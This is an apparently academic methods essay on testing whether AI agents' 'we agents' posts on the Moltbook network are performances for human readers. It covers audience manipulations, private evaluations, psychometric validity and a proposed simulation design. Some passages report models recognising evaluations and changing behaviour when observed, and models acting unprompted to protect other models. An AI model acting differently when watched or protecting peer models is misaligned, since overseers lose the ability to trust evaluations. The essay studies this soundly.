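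Telling agents that nobody is watching is different from never mentioning observers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that people who are told nobody is watching can doubt it or suspect a test. The paper argues that a model whose input never mentions an observer has no concept of one to hold a belief about. This describes the input reasonably well but goes too far about the model, which may write for human readers by default.

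The agent may also treat a note as false. Recall the imaginary model X, which makes collective-identity statements in 20% of watched runs and 4% of unwatched ones. Suppose that in half of the unwatched runs it discounts the note and writes as if people were reading. The measured unwatched rate is then:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%

The apparent audience effect falls from 16 percentage points to 8. If model X discounted the note in every run, the effect would vanish, and the researcher might conclude that human watchers had no influence on its posts. A null result is therefore informative only if there is reason to think the model believed the note.

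An agent told that no human is watching would be justified in doubting it, because researchers always record the output. "Nobody will ever read this" is false in every published experiment. "Only agents can read this forum" can be true of a test forum, but it leaves out the researcher who keeps the logs, who is the most important reader for the study. A more honest option is to have a program classify the posts and to tell the agent that no person will read them individually. This reduces the deception but introduces an automated monitor.

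### Models that recognise tests

Current models can sometimes tell that they are in an experiment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests from transcripts and often understood the tests' exact purpose. A model that can work out what a study is testing could change its answers even if it doesn't consider who is watching.

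*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from ordinary use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three proprietary families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

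These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on the answer. Asking about tests may also prime a model to see them. Using AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how transcripts rank against one another, so it doesn't change if priming makes all of them look more test-like by the same amount. But the scores can still be wrong if priming affects ambiguous transcripts more than obvious ones.

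*EvalDetectBench* cites a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 1% of runs, but they may have recognised the test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* also cites experiments in which suppressing or strengthening a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, though those experiments didn't involve forum posts.

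In an audience experiment, agents in both conditions may conclude that researchers are watching, which would remove the intended difference between the conditions. Realistic material should reduce this risk, because an agent with its usual files, a saved feed and a routine heartbeat has fewer clues than one that receives a capitalised notice about monitoring. The researcher can also check the manipulation by copying the agent's state after it has posted and asking the copy who could have read the post. Asking before the post would put the question in the agent's input, and asking the original afterwards could contaminate its later runs. The answers are only a rough guide, because a model may use the note about its audience to answer the question without having used it to write the post.

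### Choosing a description of the audience

Researchers can describe the audience in at least four ways, each of which supports a different comparison:

| Line in the agent's instructions | What it can help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of readers | How the model writes by default | The default may already assume human readers |
| "People and agents can read this forum" | The effect of a human audience, when compared with an agents-only forum | People may be read as evaluators rather than visitors |
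| "Only agents can read this forum" | What remains when human readers are absent | The agent may doubt it, or perform for other agents |
| "A program checks every post, and no person reads them" | Whether monitoring matters without human readers | The program suggests evaluation, and it works for humans |

Comparing the second and third lines comes closest to isolating the effect of a human audience, because both include agents and the third adds only people. The automated monitor provides a further check, because agents that write the same way for a program as for people are probably responding to scrutiny in general.

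Each line needs several wordings, all similar in tone. A dramatic promise of total isolation may produce dramatic posts, whoever the readers are.

The rest of the input has to agree with the line. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* shows that Moltbook's home page carries the words "Humans welcome to observe". Agents post through the API, however, and need not load that page. They can also learn about human readers from one another. Holtz cites early press accounts of agents reflecting on the novelty of being observed. If a saved feed contains a post complaining about humans taking screenshots, a line claiming that only agents can read the forum will look false. Researchers should remove such posts from the feed in every condition. The result then applies only to feeds without them, and such feeds may have been unusual on early Moltbook.

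### Comparisons that a live network allows

A live network offers comparisons that don't depend on a made-up notice, but none of them changes only the human audience.

**Public posts and private messages.** If agents spoke for AI agents as a group equally often in private messages, human readers would be a less likely explanation for their doing so in public posts. But a private message also has a specific recipient, usually a different topic and often a practical purpose. In terms of Bell's audience design, it changes the addressee as well as removing the onlookers. Agents that exchange private messages may also differ from those that only post, and their operators may still be able to read the messages. The Moltbook crawls contain only public posts and comments, so this comparison would need another source. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reviewed a large collection of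 messages that agents had written to one another rather than to the public, so such material exists.

A fairer comparison would use messages and posts by the same agent on the same topic. Even then, a difference might reflect how people write in each format, since an agent may have learned that posts contain declarations and messages contain requests.

**Periods before and after press attention.** A rise in collective-identity statements after journalists began quoting them might suggest a performance, but press coverage affects operators first. It brings in new people, who set up new agents and may ask for posts like those they have read about. Li notes that a cryptocurrency token associated with the excitement rose by 1,800%, which gave some newcomers a financial reason to seek attention. Following only agents that were active in both periods excludes the newcomers, but established operators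 may still have changed their instructions, and the feed may have changed too.

The effect of publicity is especially hard to isolate on Moltbook because the first wave came within days of the launch, the security breach, the shutdown and the change to the heartbeat. Readers could, for example, mistake the sevenfold fall in anti-human statements after the restart for a sign that agents became more guarded as their human audience grew, but other topics also declined over the same break. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) notes that patterns from such an early stage may not last as the platform develops.

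Human attention affects an agent only when something in the agent's input mentions it, such as a search result or another agent's post, so the date of a news story is also a poor guide to when agents learned of it. Researchers could instead find the first post in a thread that mentions the attention, and compare the comments before and after it. The people and agents drawn to the thread may change at the same time, so comments by agents who posted both before and after would again be the better evidence.

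**Times when the operator is away.** The post about operators' off-hours in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* suggests comparing what an agent posts at night with what it posts during the working day. This could show whether its writing changes when its operator is less likely to be present. But at night the agent may also have fewer tasks to write about and see a different feed, and its operator is less likely to order a post. The agent may not know that the operator is asleep, and a crawl doesn't record the operator's time zone. Most importantly, the operator is only one member of the human audience.

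One agent in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* described Moltbook as the place where it says things it "can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". If that description is accurate, the agent's writing varies with the setting. But tourism posts also have human readers, who want to know about the noodles. The difference would therefore show that the agent adapts to a task and a genre, but not what it would write if no people were reading.

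## Checking public posts against private evaluations

The sixth premise of the naive inference is that a tendency seen in posts carries over to other settings. A researcher can check this with a private evaluation, testing the same model or agent away from the network and withholding the results from other agents and the public. The model is still observed in a private evaluation, since the researcher reads its answers and it may recognise the test.

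A private evaluation can show whether a tendency seen in an agent's public posts also appears elsewhere. It usually changes the task, the feed and the audience together, so if the tendency doesn't appear, the evaluation can't show which change was responsible.

### Three kinds of private evaluation

The simplest method is to ask the agent about its attitudes. The second is to give it choices that have consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' terms for what these two methods measure. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. The third method is to test the base model without the persona file or memory, using either questions or choices.

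| Private evaluation | Example | What has the tendency being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | "Do AI agents have interests in common?" | The configured agent, as it describes itself |
| Giving the agent choices | Divide ten hours of computing time between an AI agent's project and a person's | The configured agent, as it acts |
| Testing the bare base model | The same question or choice, without the agent's files | The base model with its default character |

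If an agent gives AI recipients 70% of the computing time when it has its files and 50% when it doesn't, the favouritism is a disposition of the agent as configured with those files. None of the three evaluations tests the agent and its operator together, because the operator isn't there to revise the instructions.

A post that declares "we agents must look after each other" is a kind of self-description, so asking the agent whether it feels loyal to other agents compares one statement with another. The agent's choices provide more independent evidence.

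In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a test of this kind for several Claude models. The model could move between four virtual rooms full of letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The researchers first let the model explore freely, then added costs and rewards to see whether it would still make the same choices. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others.

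A researcher could adapt this to collective identity by filling one room with requests from AI agents and another with the same requests from people. An agent that kept giving up extra points to help other agents would provide better evidence of loyalty than one that only recommended helping them. But the points would still be part of a game, which the model might treat as fiction.

### What a match or a mismatch can mean

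Posts and private tests can agree or disagree in four ways, each of which has several explanations:

| Public posts | Private test | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency present | Present | The tendency carries over to other settings; or the persona file produces it in both; or the test repeats the posts' wording and gets the same response |
| Present | Absent | The agent performs for human readers; or the feed prompts the statements and the test has no feed; or the test is too insensitive |
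| Absent | Present | The agent holds back when people can read its posts; or the topic seldom comes up in its feed; or the test question suggests the answer |
| Absent | Absent | The agent has no such tendency; or it needs circumstances that neither setting provides; or the agent holds back in both |

An agent may speak for AI agents in public but not in a private test. How strongly this suggests that its posts were for show depends on how often the test misses a real tendency. Suppose a researcher considers only two explanations, performance and a real tendency that also appears outside the posts, and thinks them equally likely beforehand. The test is negative for 90% of performing agents, but also for 50% of agents with a real tendency. A negative result then raises the probability of performance only from 50% to 64% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)). If the test missed just 10% of real tendencies, the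 probability would rise to 90%.

Mismatches can also come from the answers that a test allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models. One ranking came from asking the models to compare values in the abstract, and the other from their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, probably because the remaining answers reflected stronger preferences.

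When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they picked a side too rarely to produce a useful ranking. The researchers did not change the audience, so the same model can look consistent or inconsistent for reasons unrelated to it.

A match between public posts and private evaluations doesn't prove a stable disposition either. If an agent's SOUL.md describes it as a defender of AI rights, it will probably defend them in both settings until its operator replaces the file. Testing the base model alone would help expose this.

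A very agreeable model is harder to detect. In a public post, it may write "yes, we agents should stick together" because the thread takes that view. In a private evaluation, it may endorse solidarity because the question seems to invite a yes. Its public and private answers would match even if it had no particular attachment to other agents. Removing the persona file wouldn't help, because the agreeableness comes from the base model.

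### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to deal with this problem. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and shows how every measure correlates with every other.

Suppose a researcher scores 200 agents on collective identity and on general agreeableness, using both their posts and their private choices. The choice test for agreeableness might record how often an agent gives up its preferred option when a partner objects. The results are invented:

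| | Identity, posts | Agreeableness, posts | Identity, choices | Agreeableness, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, posts | (0.60) | | | |
| Agreeableness, posts | 0.45 | (0.65) | | |
| Identity, choices | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.50) | |
| Agreeableness, choices | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.55) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The others are correlations between different measures.

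The first check is for convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same trait should agree. Here the correlation is 0.35 for collective identity and 0.30 for agreeableness. The second is for discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should agree less. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to check ergonomic assessments, sets out two comparisons for this. The correlation for one trait across methods should exceed the correlations between different traits, both across methods and within one method.

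Collective identity passes the first comparison, since 0.35 is well above 0.10 and 0.12. It fails the second, because identity and agreeableness correlate at 0.45 when the researcher measures both from posts. Something about measuring from posts raises both scores together, perhaps a feed full of friendly calls for unity or a coder who counts any warm reply as a sign of both traits. The choice tests separate the traits better, with a correlation of 0.25.

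If collective identity in posts had instead correlated as strongly with agreeableness in private choices as with identity in private choices, the researcher would have little reason to think that "we agents" posts measured anything but agreeableness.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks. It checks whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do.

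The matrix can't show whether the tendency belongs to the base model, because a persona file that influences both posts and choices can raise the correlation of 0.35. It also can't show how much the setting changes agents' behavior, because correlations compare how agents rank, not how often they do something. If every agent spoke for AI agents exactly four times as often in public as in private, the correlation would be perfect. Researchers therefore have to compare the rates as well.

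### How unreliable measures limit agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between agents rather than chance. A researcher can estimate it by randomly splitting each agent's posts into two halves, scoring them separately, correlating the scores and then adjusting for the smaller number of posts in each half. Two measures can't be expected to agree with each other better than their reliabilities allow:

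expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With reliabilities of 0.6 for posts and 0.5 for choices, the researcher should expect a correlation of at most √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55, even if both measure exactly the same disposition. The invented correlation of 0.35 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.64 (0.35 / 0.55), which looks much less like a mismatch.

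A small sample can still give a result above or below the expected value by chance. The 95% confidence interval around 0.35 runs from about −0.05 to 0.65 with 25 agents, and from about 0.22 to 0.47 with 200.

More observations per agent raise the limit. Four times as many posts and choices would raise the two reliabilities to about 0.86 and 0.80, and the limit to about 0.83. As with the effective sample size, this works only if the additional observations are independent.

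It is hardly worth comparing one post from an agent with one of its private answers, because two separately generated answers can differ through sampling alone. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues note this about their public and off-the-record surveys.

### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Researchers can't replace most choice tests with a questionnaire, because models don't reliably act as they describe themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave personality questionnaires to 12 models trained to follow instructions, then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (changing an answer to suit the user). Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

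A prompt describing an agreeable persona greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed their sycophancy (p = 0.67). Persona files had obvious effects in the Columbia experiment, but that experiment measured how agents wrote, and questionnaire answers are also writing. A persona file might therefore lead an agent to declare loyalty to other agents both on Moltbook and in a private interview without changing how it treats them.

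One objection is that personality measures predict particular acts poorly in people too, as Mischel argued. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites human research in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, such as self-control, correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. Two studies from 2026 tested the models' self-reports under more favourable conditions.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The models also responded five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of those responses.

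The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the result. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

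The self-reports also depended on the type of question. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits produced unrelated rankings of the models (r = −0.07). A researcher who finds that an agent's posts don't match its questionnaire answers should therefore check whether two questionnaires would give matching results.

Contreras also had three language models rate the responses. Self-reported responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. If language models code both the posts and the private answers in a Moltbook study, the apparent agreement may partly reflect similarities in how models judge text.

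Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. Each model went through about 54 runs with different settings, and the researchers correlated its answers with its behaviour across the runs. Some runs put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, and others put them in separate conversations:

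| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding the implicit bias task, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour in the same conversation was 0.40, similar to what studies find for people's intentions and actions. On the implicit bias task, stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses, so a self-report can be consistently wrong and still predict behaviour. When self-reports and behaviour came from separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still had a statistically significant positive overall correlation. Personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link with behaviour for any of the other nine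 models.

The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can create a match between a model's answers and its behaviour. The models answered the questionnaire fairly similarly in both kinds of run (r = 0.59), but their behaviour in one kind didn't predict their behaviour in the other (r = −0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that when the questionnaire was still in the models' input, it influenced their behaviour.

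An agent that has just professed loyalty to other agents might favour them in the next task because it is continuing the same conversation. The researcher should therefore put the questions to one copy of the agent and the choices to another. If the agent has memory, a new session with the same copy may not be enough, because its notes could mention the first test.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said about a shared decision with how they had made it. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Each player chose one of nine locations. More distant locations offered a larger reward but a greater risk of attack. The pair ended up midway between the two choices and shared the outcome. Each player then rated its own share of the credit or blame.

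The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each player gave to its partner's preferences. People who claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures tended to give their partners less weight (r = −0.25). The link was weaker among agents (r = −0.15). After the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices, the correlation weakened to −0.13 for people and to −0.04 for agents, where it was no longer significant. The agents' statements about responsibility were largely unrelated to how much they compromised.

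The rating scale may be part of the reason. Agents chose its midpoint on 74% of trials, which limits how strongly their ratings could correlate with anything else. The difference between −0.04 and −0.13 is also not quite statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the link is weak among these agents than that they differ from people. Since all the agents ran on one model, the study can't show whether models that accept more responsibility also compromise more.

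### Whether models favour other AI systems

A private test of collective identity should check whether a model treats AI systems better than people in comparable circumstances. Existing studies have measured several versions of this preference, and a model may show one without the others.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models mostly preferred the model-written description, and did so more often than human judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzes the published version and reports that the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

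Żatuchin then tested whether models favoured their own text beyond this shared preference. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The test would very probably have detected a five-point advantage, but it can't rule out a two- or three-point advantage.

A model can prefer the style of model-written prose whoever the author is, so a shared taste for it isn't loyalty. A better test of loyalty would keep the text the same and change only whether it is labeled as written by a person or an AI.

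Favouring AI as a subject is different again. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10% when all other details stayed the same. This may reflect enthusiasm for the AI industry in the training data, and the higher salaries would go to human employees.

The conformity experiment by Soffer and colleagues comes closer, but models' extra trust in fellow AI assistants didn't extend to every AI system. When wrong answers came from GPT models, which the prompt presented as a different family, the tested models adopted them only 6.9% of the time, compared with 11.8% for wrong answers from human participants. This difference is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to AI.

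A model still gives up nothing by trusting an answer. In the game used in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, giving more points to one recipient meant giving fewer to another. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups, and the agents favoured recipients from their own. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the favouritism disappeared. If the agents had been loyal to AI systems against humans, the favouritism should have persisted or grown.

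Wang and colleagues attribute the change to a learned norm about treating humans well. But describing the recipients as human also told the agents that people were involved, so the agents may have behaved more fairly because they had a human audience. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the recipients human and varying whether the agents believe those people will learn who allocated the points.

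There is also evidence that models favour AI systems in their actions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it evaluated sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. Protecting one particular model is narrower than siding with AI agents as a group, so a model could do that without ever writing "we agents" on a forum.

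## A worked study design that combines the comparisons

Most of the experiments described so far change one component and keep the rest fixed, so their results may hold only for the model or persona they used. The following design is for a larger study of collective-identity statements that varies several components together. It is an illustration that nobody has run, so any results mentioned are predictions.

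### The 72 combinations

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Base model | Four models from different developers |
| Persona file | A gardener; an assistant that describes itself as an AI; a defender of AI rights |
| Memory | No notes; notes from earlier visits to the forum |
| Believed audience | "People and agents can read this forum"; "Only agents can read this forum"; "Only agents can read this forum, and a program checks every post" |

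Crossing these settings gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, or cells. The researcher runs 20 separate networks for each cell, which makes 1,440 runs.

Each network has 20 agents. Before the run, the researcher picks one of them at random to get the cell's model, persona and memory. The other 19 run on a mixture of the four models and have ordinary personas, drawn afresh for each network. All 20 see the same line about the audience, so that they don't contradict one another about who can read the forum. Only the chosen agent's output counts as data, because agents that read each other's posts aren't independent. Choosing it beforehand stops the researcher from picking the agent with the most striking posts.

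Roytburg and Ippolito's simulator would be a good starting point, but it needs changes. Its system prompt describes Moltbook as a platform "for AI agents and their humans", and one of its example personas works for a named person. Both would undermine a claim that only agents can read the forum. The forum should also have an invented name, because newer models may have learned that people visit Moltbook.

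The simulator prompts agents to take a different angle from their recent activity, which might discourage them from repeating a claim. It also prompts each agent repeatedly until it writes a post or comment or runs out of attempts. The new version should remove the instruction to vary and let agents leave without posting. The chosen agent gets exactly ten turns, so that models that post often don't get more opportunities than others.

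Roytburg and Ippolito's 20-agent runs each took about 12 GPU-hours for roughly 30 turns per agent. With ten turns per agent and models of similar size, 1,440 runs would take about 5,800 GPU-hours, or a month on their eight-GPU machine.

### The control topic and the coding rule

The chosen agent writes its first post before it has read anything. It then sees a feed that includes two prepared threads. One is about a court ruling that affects AI agents, since legal and governance news had the highest rate of identity claims in the study by Cha and Kim. The other, a neutral control, is about a library's plan to shorten its opening hours. Two posts in the first thread use the phrase "we agents", and two in the second use "we readers". An agent that simply adopts the group language of a thread should do so in both.

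The main outcome is whether the agent makes at least one strong identity claim in its ten turns. Cha and Kim's coding rule is a good basis for this, with two changes. Their rule excludes role-play, which could remove the claims that the defender persona produces, so coders should include it. The rule also includes "deflationary" claims, which explicitly disavow a strong position, so an agent that wrote "we agents are tools and should have no rights" might count as making a strong claim. Coders should therefore record whether a text supports or rejects the group's interests, and only support should count toward the main outcome. For the library thread, coders ask the same questions about readers.

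Two people code the texts because the two language models that Cha and Kim used agreed poorly on strong claims. The coders practise on pilot runs until they agree well. The study also reports how often agents identify with AI agents at all, since the two models agreed much better on that question.

Another model rewrites the texts in a plain style to hide the base model. The researcher then replaces remarks that could reveal the audience condition, such as "to the people reading this", with neutral wording. Someone who doesn't code for the main analysis checks that this hasn't removed a distinction between agents and humans. The coders receive the texts in random order, without names or conditions. After coding, they guess which audience line each agent saw. Random guesses would be right about a third of the time, so a much higher score would mean that the blinding had failed.

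The persona is harder to hide from coders, since the gardener may keep mentioning tomatoes. Coders' expectations are therefore more likely to bias the persona comparison than the audience comparison.

### The follow-up private evaluation

After the tenth turn, the researcher makes two copies of the agent and puts each in a separate session without the feed. One copy repeatedly divides ten hours of computing time between an AI agent's project and a person's. The researcher swaps the owner labels between trials so that a preference for a project isn't mistaken for a preference for its owner. The researcher also runs the test on each base model without any agent files.

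The other copy writes a short note to a future instance of itself in a different setting. This task comes from *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, which asked operators to pass it to their agents and return the answer unedited. The task doesn't mention other agents, so if "we agents" appears in the note, the agent isn't just echoing the question.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues instead collected off-the-record answers at every turn. Doing the same here would show when public and private answers began to differ, but it would require many more model calls.

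### What five accounts predict

| Account | Believed audience | Base model | Persona | First post | "We readers" | Private choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance for humans | More claims when people can read | May differ | Little difference | Claims if people can read | May also increase when people can read | No favouritism |
| Stable disposition of the model | Little difference | Differs, unless all four share it | Little difference | Claims | Rarer than "we agents" | Favour AI agents |
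| Effect of persona | Little difference | Little difference | Mostly the defender | Claims by the defender | Rarer than "we agents" | Favour AI agents, with the defender persona |
| Imitation of the feed | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | No claims | As common as "we agents" | No favouritism |
| Imitation of a genre | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Claims | As common, if the genre is forum talk in general | No favouritism |

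Real results may match several rows at once. For example, the defender persona might make most of the claims and also make more claims when people can read the posts. If an audience effect appears with every persona and memory state, the model also has a stable disposition to perform.

The design can't fully separate three pairs of accounts:

| Pair | Why they can look alike | What would help |
|---|---|---|
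| Performance for humans and imitation of the feed | The other 19 agents may perform for people, and the chosen agent may copy them | Replaying the same saved feed with each audience line |
| Performance for humans and imitation of a genre | An agent that doubts the line may write for people in every condition | Evidence that the agent believed the line |
| Stable disposition and imitation of a genre | All four models may share the tendency, and stories about AI networks would also favour "we agents" over "we readers" | A more sensitive private test, in a format unlike a forum or a story |

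None of the five accounts makes a clear prediction about memory. The design varies memory to test whether findings about new agents also hold for agents with a history. A researcher who cares more about the feed could instead give every agent the same notes and vary whether the prepared threads contain the group claims. The design would still have 72 cells and would test imitation of the feed much more directly.

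The platform's instructions are the same in every run, so the study can't show whether they contribute to the claims.

### How many runs the study needs

Suppose the chosen agent makes a claim in 20% of runs when people can read the forum and 10% when only agents can. The study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference of this size. For a test at the 5% level, the number of runs in each group is:

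n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the groups. The study therefore needs about 200 runs per group.

| Comparison | Runs per group | Power to tell 10% from 20% |
|---|---|---|
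| Two audiences, all models together | 480 | 99% |
| Two models, all audiences together | 360 | 97% |
| Two audiences within one model | 120 | 59% |
| Two audiences within one model and persona | 40 | 24% |

The design is large enough to detect an average audience effect, but not to reliably detect an effect of the same size within each model. This is a serious limitation because an average can mislead. If one model rose from 10% to 50% and the other three stayed at 10%, the average would rise from 10% to 20%. The study would easily detect a jump of 40 percentage points in one model, but it would miss a 10-point effect in a given model about four times in ten.

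Reaching 200 runs per audience within each model would take 34 networks per cell, or 2,448 runs. Showing that two models respond differently to the audience would take even more. If one model's rate rises from 10% to 20% and the other's stays at 10%, the study needs about 340 runs per audience in each model, or 4,104 in all. Alternatively, the study could keep the original 1,440 runs and test two models instead of four, which gives 240 runs per audience within each model.

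The starting rate of 10% is a guess. In Cha and Kim's data, 3% of posts that weren't about outside events contained a strong claim. If each of an agent's ten turns had an independent 3% chance of containing one, about 26% of runs would contain a claim, but if 3% of agents made claims every time and the others never did, only 3% of runs would. The researcher should estimate the rate in a pilot study, because telling 3% from 6% would take about 750 runs per group, more than the design has for any audience.

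Coding errors also increase the number of runs needed. Suppose coders miss the claim in 20% of the runs that contain it and wrongly record it in 3% of the runs that don't. True rates of 10% and 20% would then appear as 10.7% and 18.4%, and the study would need about 325 runs per group. The main comparison would still have enough runs.

### Checking the design against PIMMUR

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six criteria for valid simulations of societies of language-model agents. Its September 2026 version audits 576 studies, of which only 14 met all six.

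| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it | This design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% | Meets it |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a researcher's summary of what others did | 92.6% | Meets it |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information across rounds | 83.5% | Meets it, since agents without old notes still remember the current run |
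| Minimal control | The prompts don't prescribe the behaviour under study | 46.7% | Partly meets it |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the study is testing | 37.7% | Needs a test |
| Realism | Claims of resemblance to human society rest on real-world data, not just a theoretical model | 36.1% | Needs a comparison with Moltbook |

The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. The percentages for minimal control are also rough, because language models made the judgements and sometimes misclassified an ordinary personality description as excessive control.

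Prescriptive prompts can create the result a study reports. In one simulation of fake news, agents were told to show confirmation bias. When *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated it without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The paper's criterion against such prompts allows researchers to assign a trait when they want to study its effect, so the defender persona doesn't break it. It's less clear whether the prepared "we agents" posts do. The paper's test for excessive control is whether the simulation would still run without an instruction but the claims would disappear. The simulation would run without these posts, but the claims might disappear, which is another reason to vary the posts instead of including them in every run.

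*The PIMMUR Principles* tested for unawareness by showing six models each study's instructions and asking them to infer its purpose. A study failed if at least three models inferred it correctly. None of the bargaining games passed, compared with 87.5% of open-ended agent societies, though the audit included only ten such societies. A forum with no stated goal should do fairly well, but the audience line could reveal the study's purpose. The researcher should run this test on the instructions for all 72 cells and reword any that fail.

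The criteria are meant for simulations that make claims about human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* says they don't apply to studies that only test whether a group of machines shows a certain behaviour, as this one does. The design could therefore fail on realism and still be a sound experiment on the four models. Realism matters when someone uses the results to explain posts on Moltbook.

### From the simulation to a live network

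Unlike many agents on Moltbook, a simulated agent has no operator who revises its instructions and no work outside the forum. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes Moltbook agents as personal assistants and coding agents that post alongside their main jobs, so their posts may draw on tasks that a simulation leaves out. The simulation also lacks breaking news, spam and thousands of unfamiliar accounts.

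Attention is probably more even in a small simulation too. The Gini coefficient was 0.49 for comments received in Roytburg and Ippolito's networks and 0.992 for upvotes on early Moltbook. These measure different things in networks of very different sizes, but a simulated agent is less likely to see a feed dominated by a few popular accounts.

A live experiment like the one by Wilson and colleagues would restore much of this setting. It could repeat the persona and model comparisons with 20 or more agents per condition instead of one. It couldn't repeat the audience comparison, because people can read Moltbook regardless of what an agent is told. The agents would also share one network rather than provide 20 independent ones.

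Corpus data can test the simulation's predictions without adding agents to the site. The researcher should write these predictions down before looking at the data:

| If the simulation supports | The corpus should show |
|---|---|
| Performance for humans | The same agents make more claims after a post in the thread mentions human readers |
| Stable disposition of the model | Accounts that name different base models make claims at different rates on the same topics |
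| Effect of persona | The same accounts keep making claims, including in threads where nobody else does |
| Imitation of the feed | An agent makes more claims in threads that already contain one than in its other threads that day |
| Imitation of a genre | New accounts make claims in their first posts, across many topics |

Each pattern has other possible causes. An account that keeps making claims may have an operator who asks for them. Agents may seek out threads about their favourite subject, which would look like imitation of the feed. A new account may have read the forum before its first post, unlike the chosen agent in the simulation.

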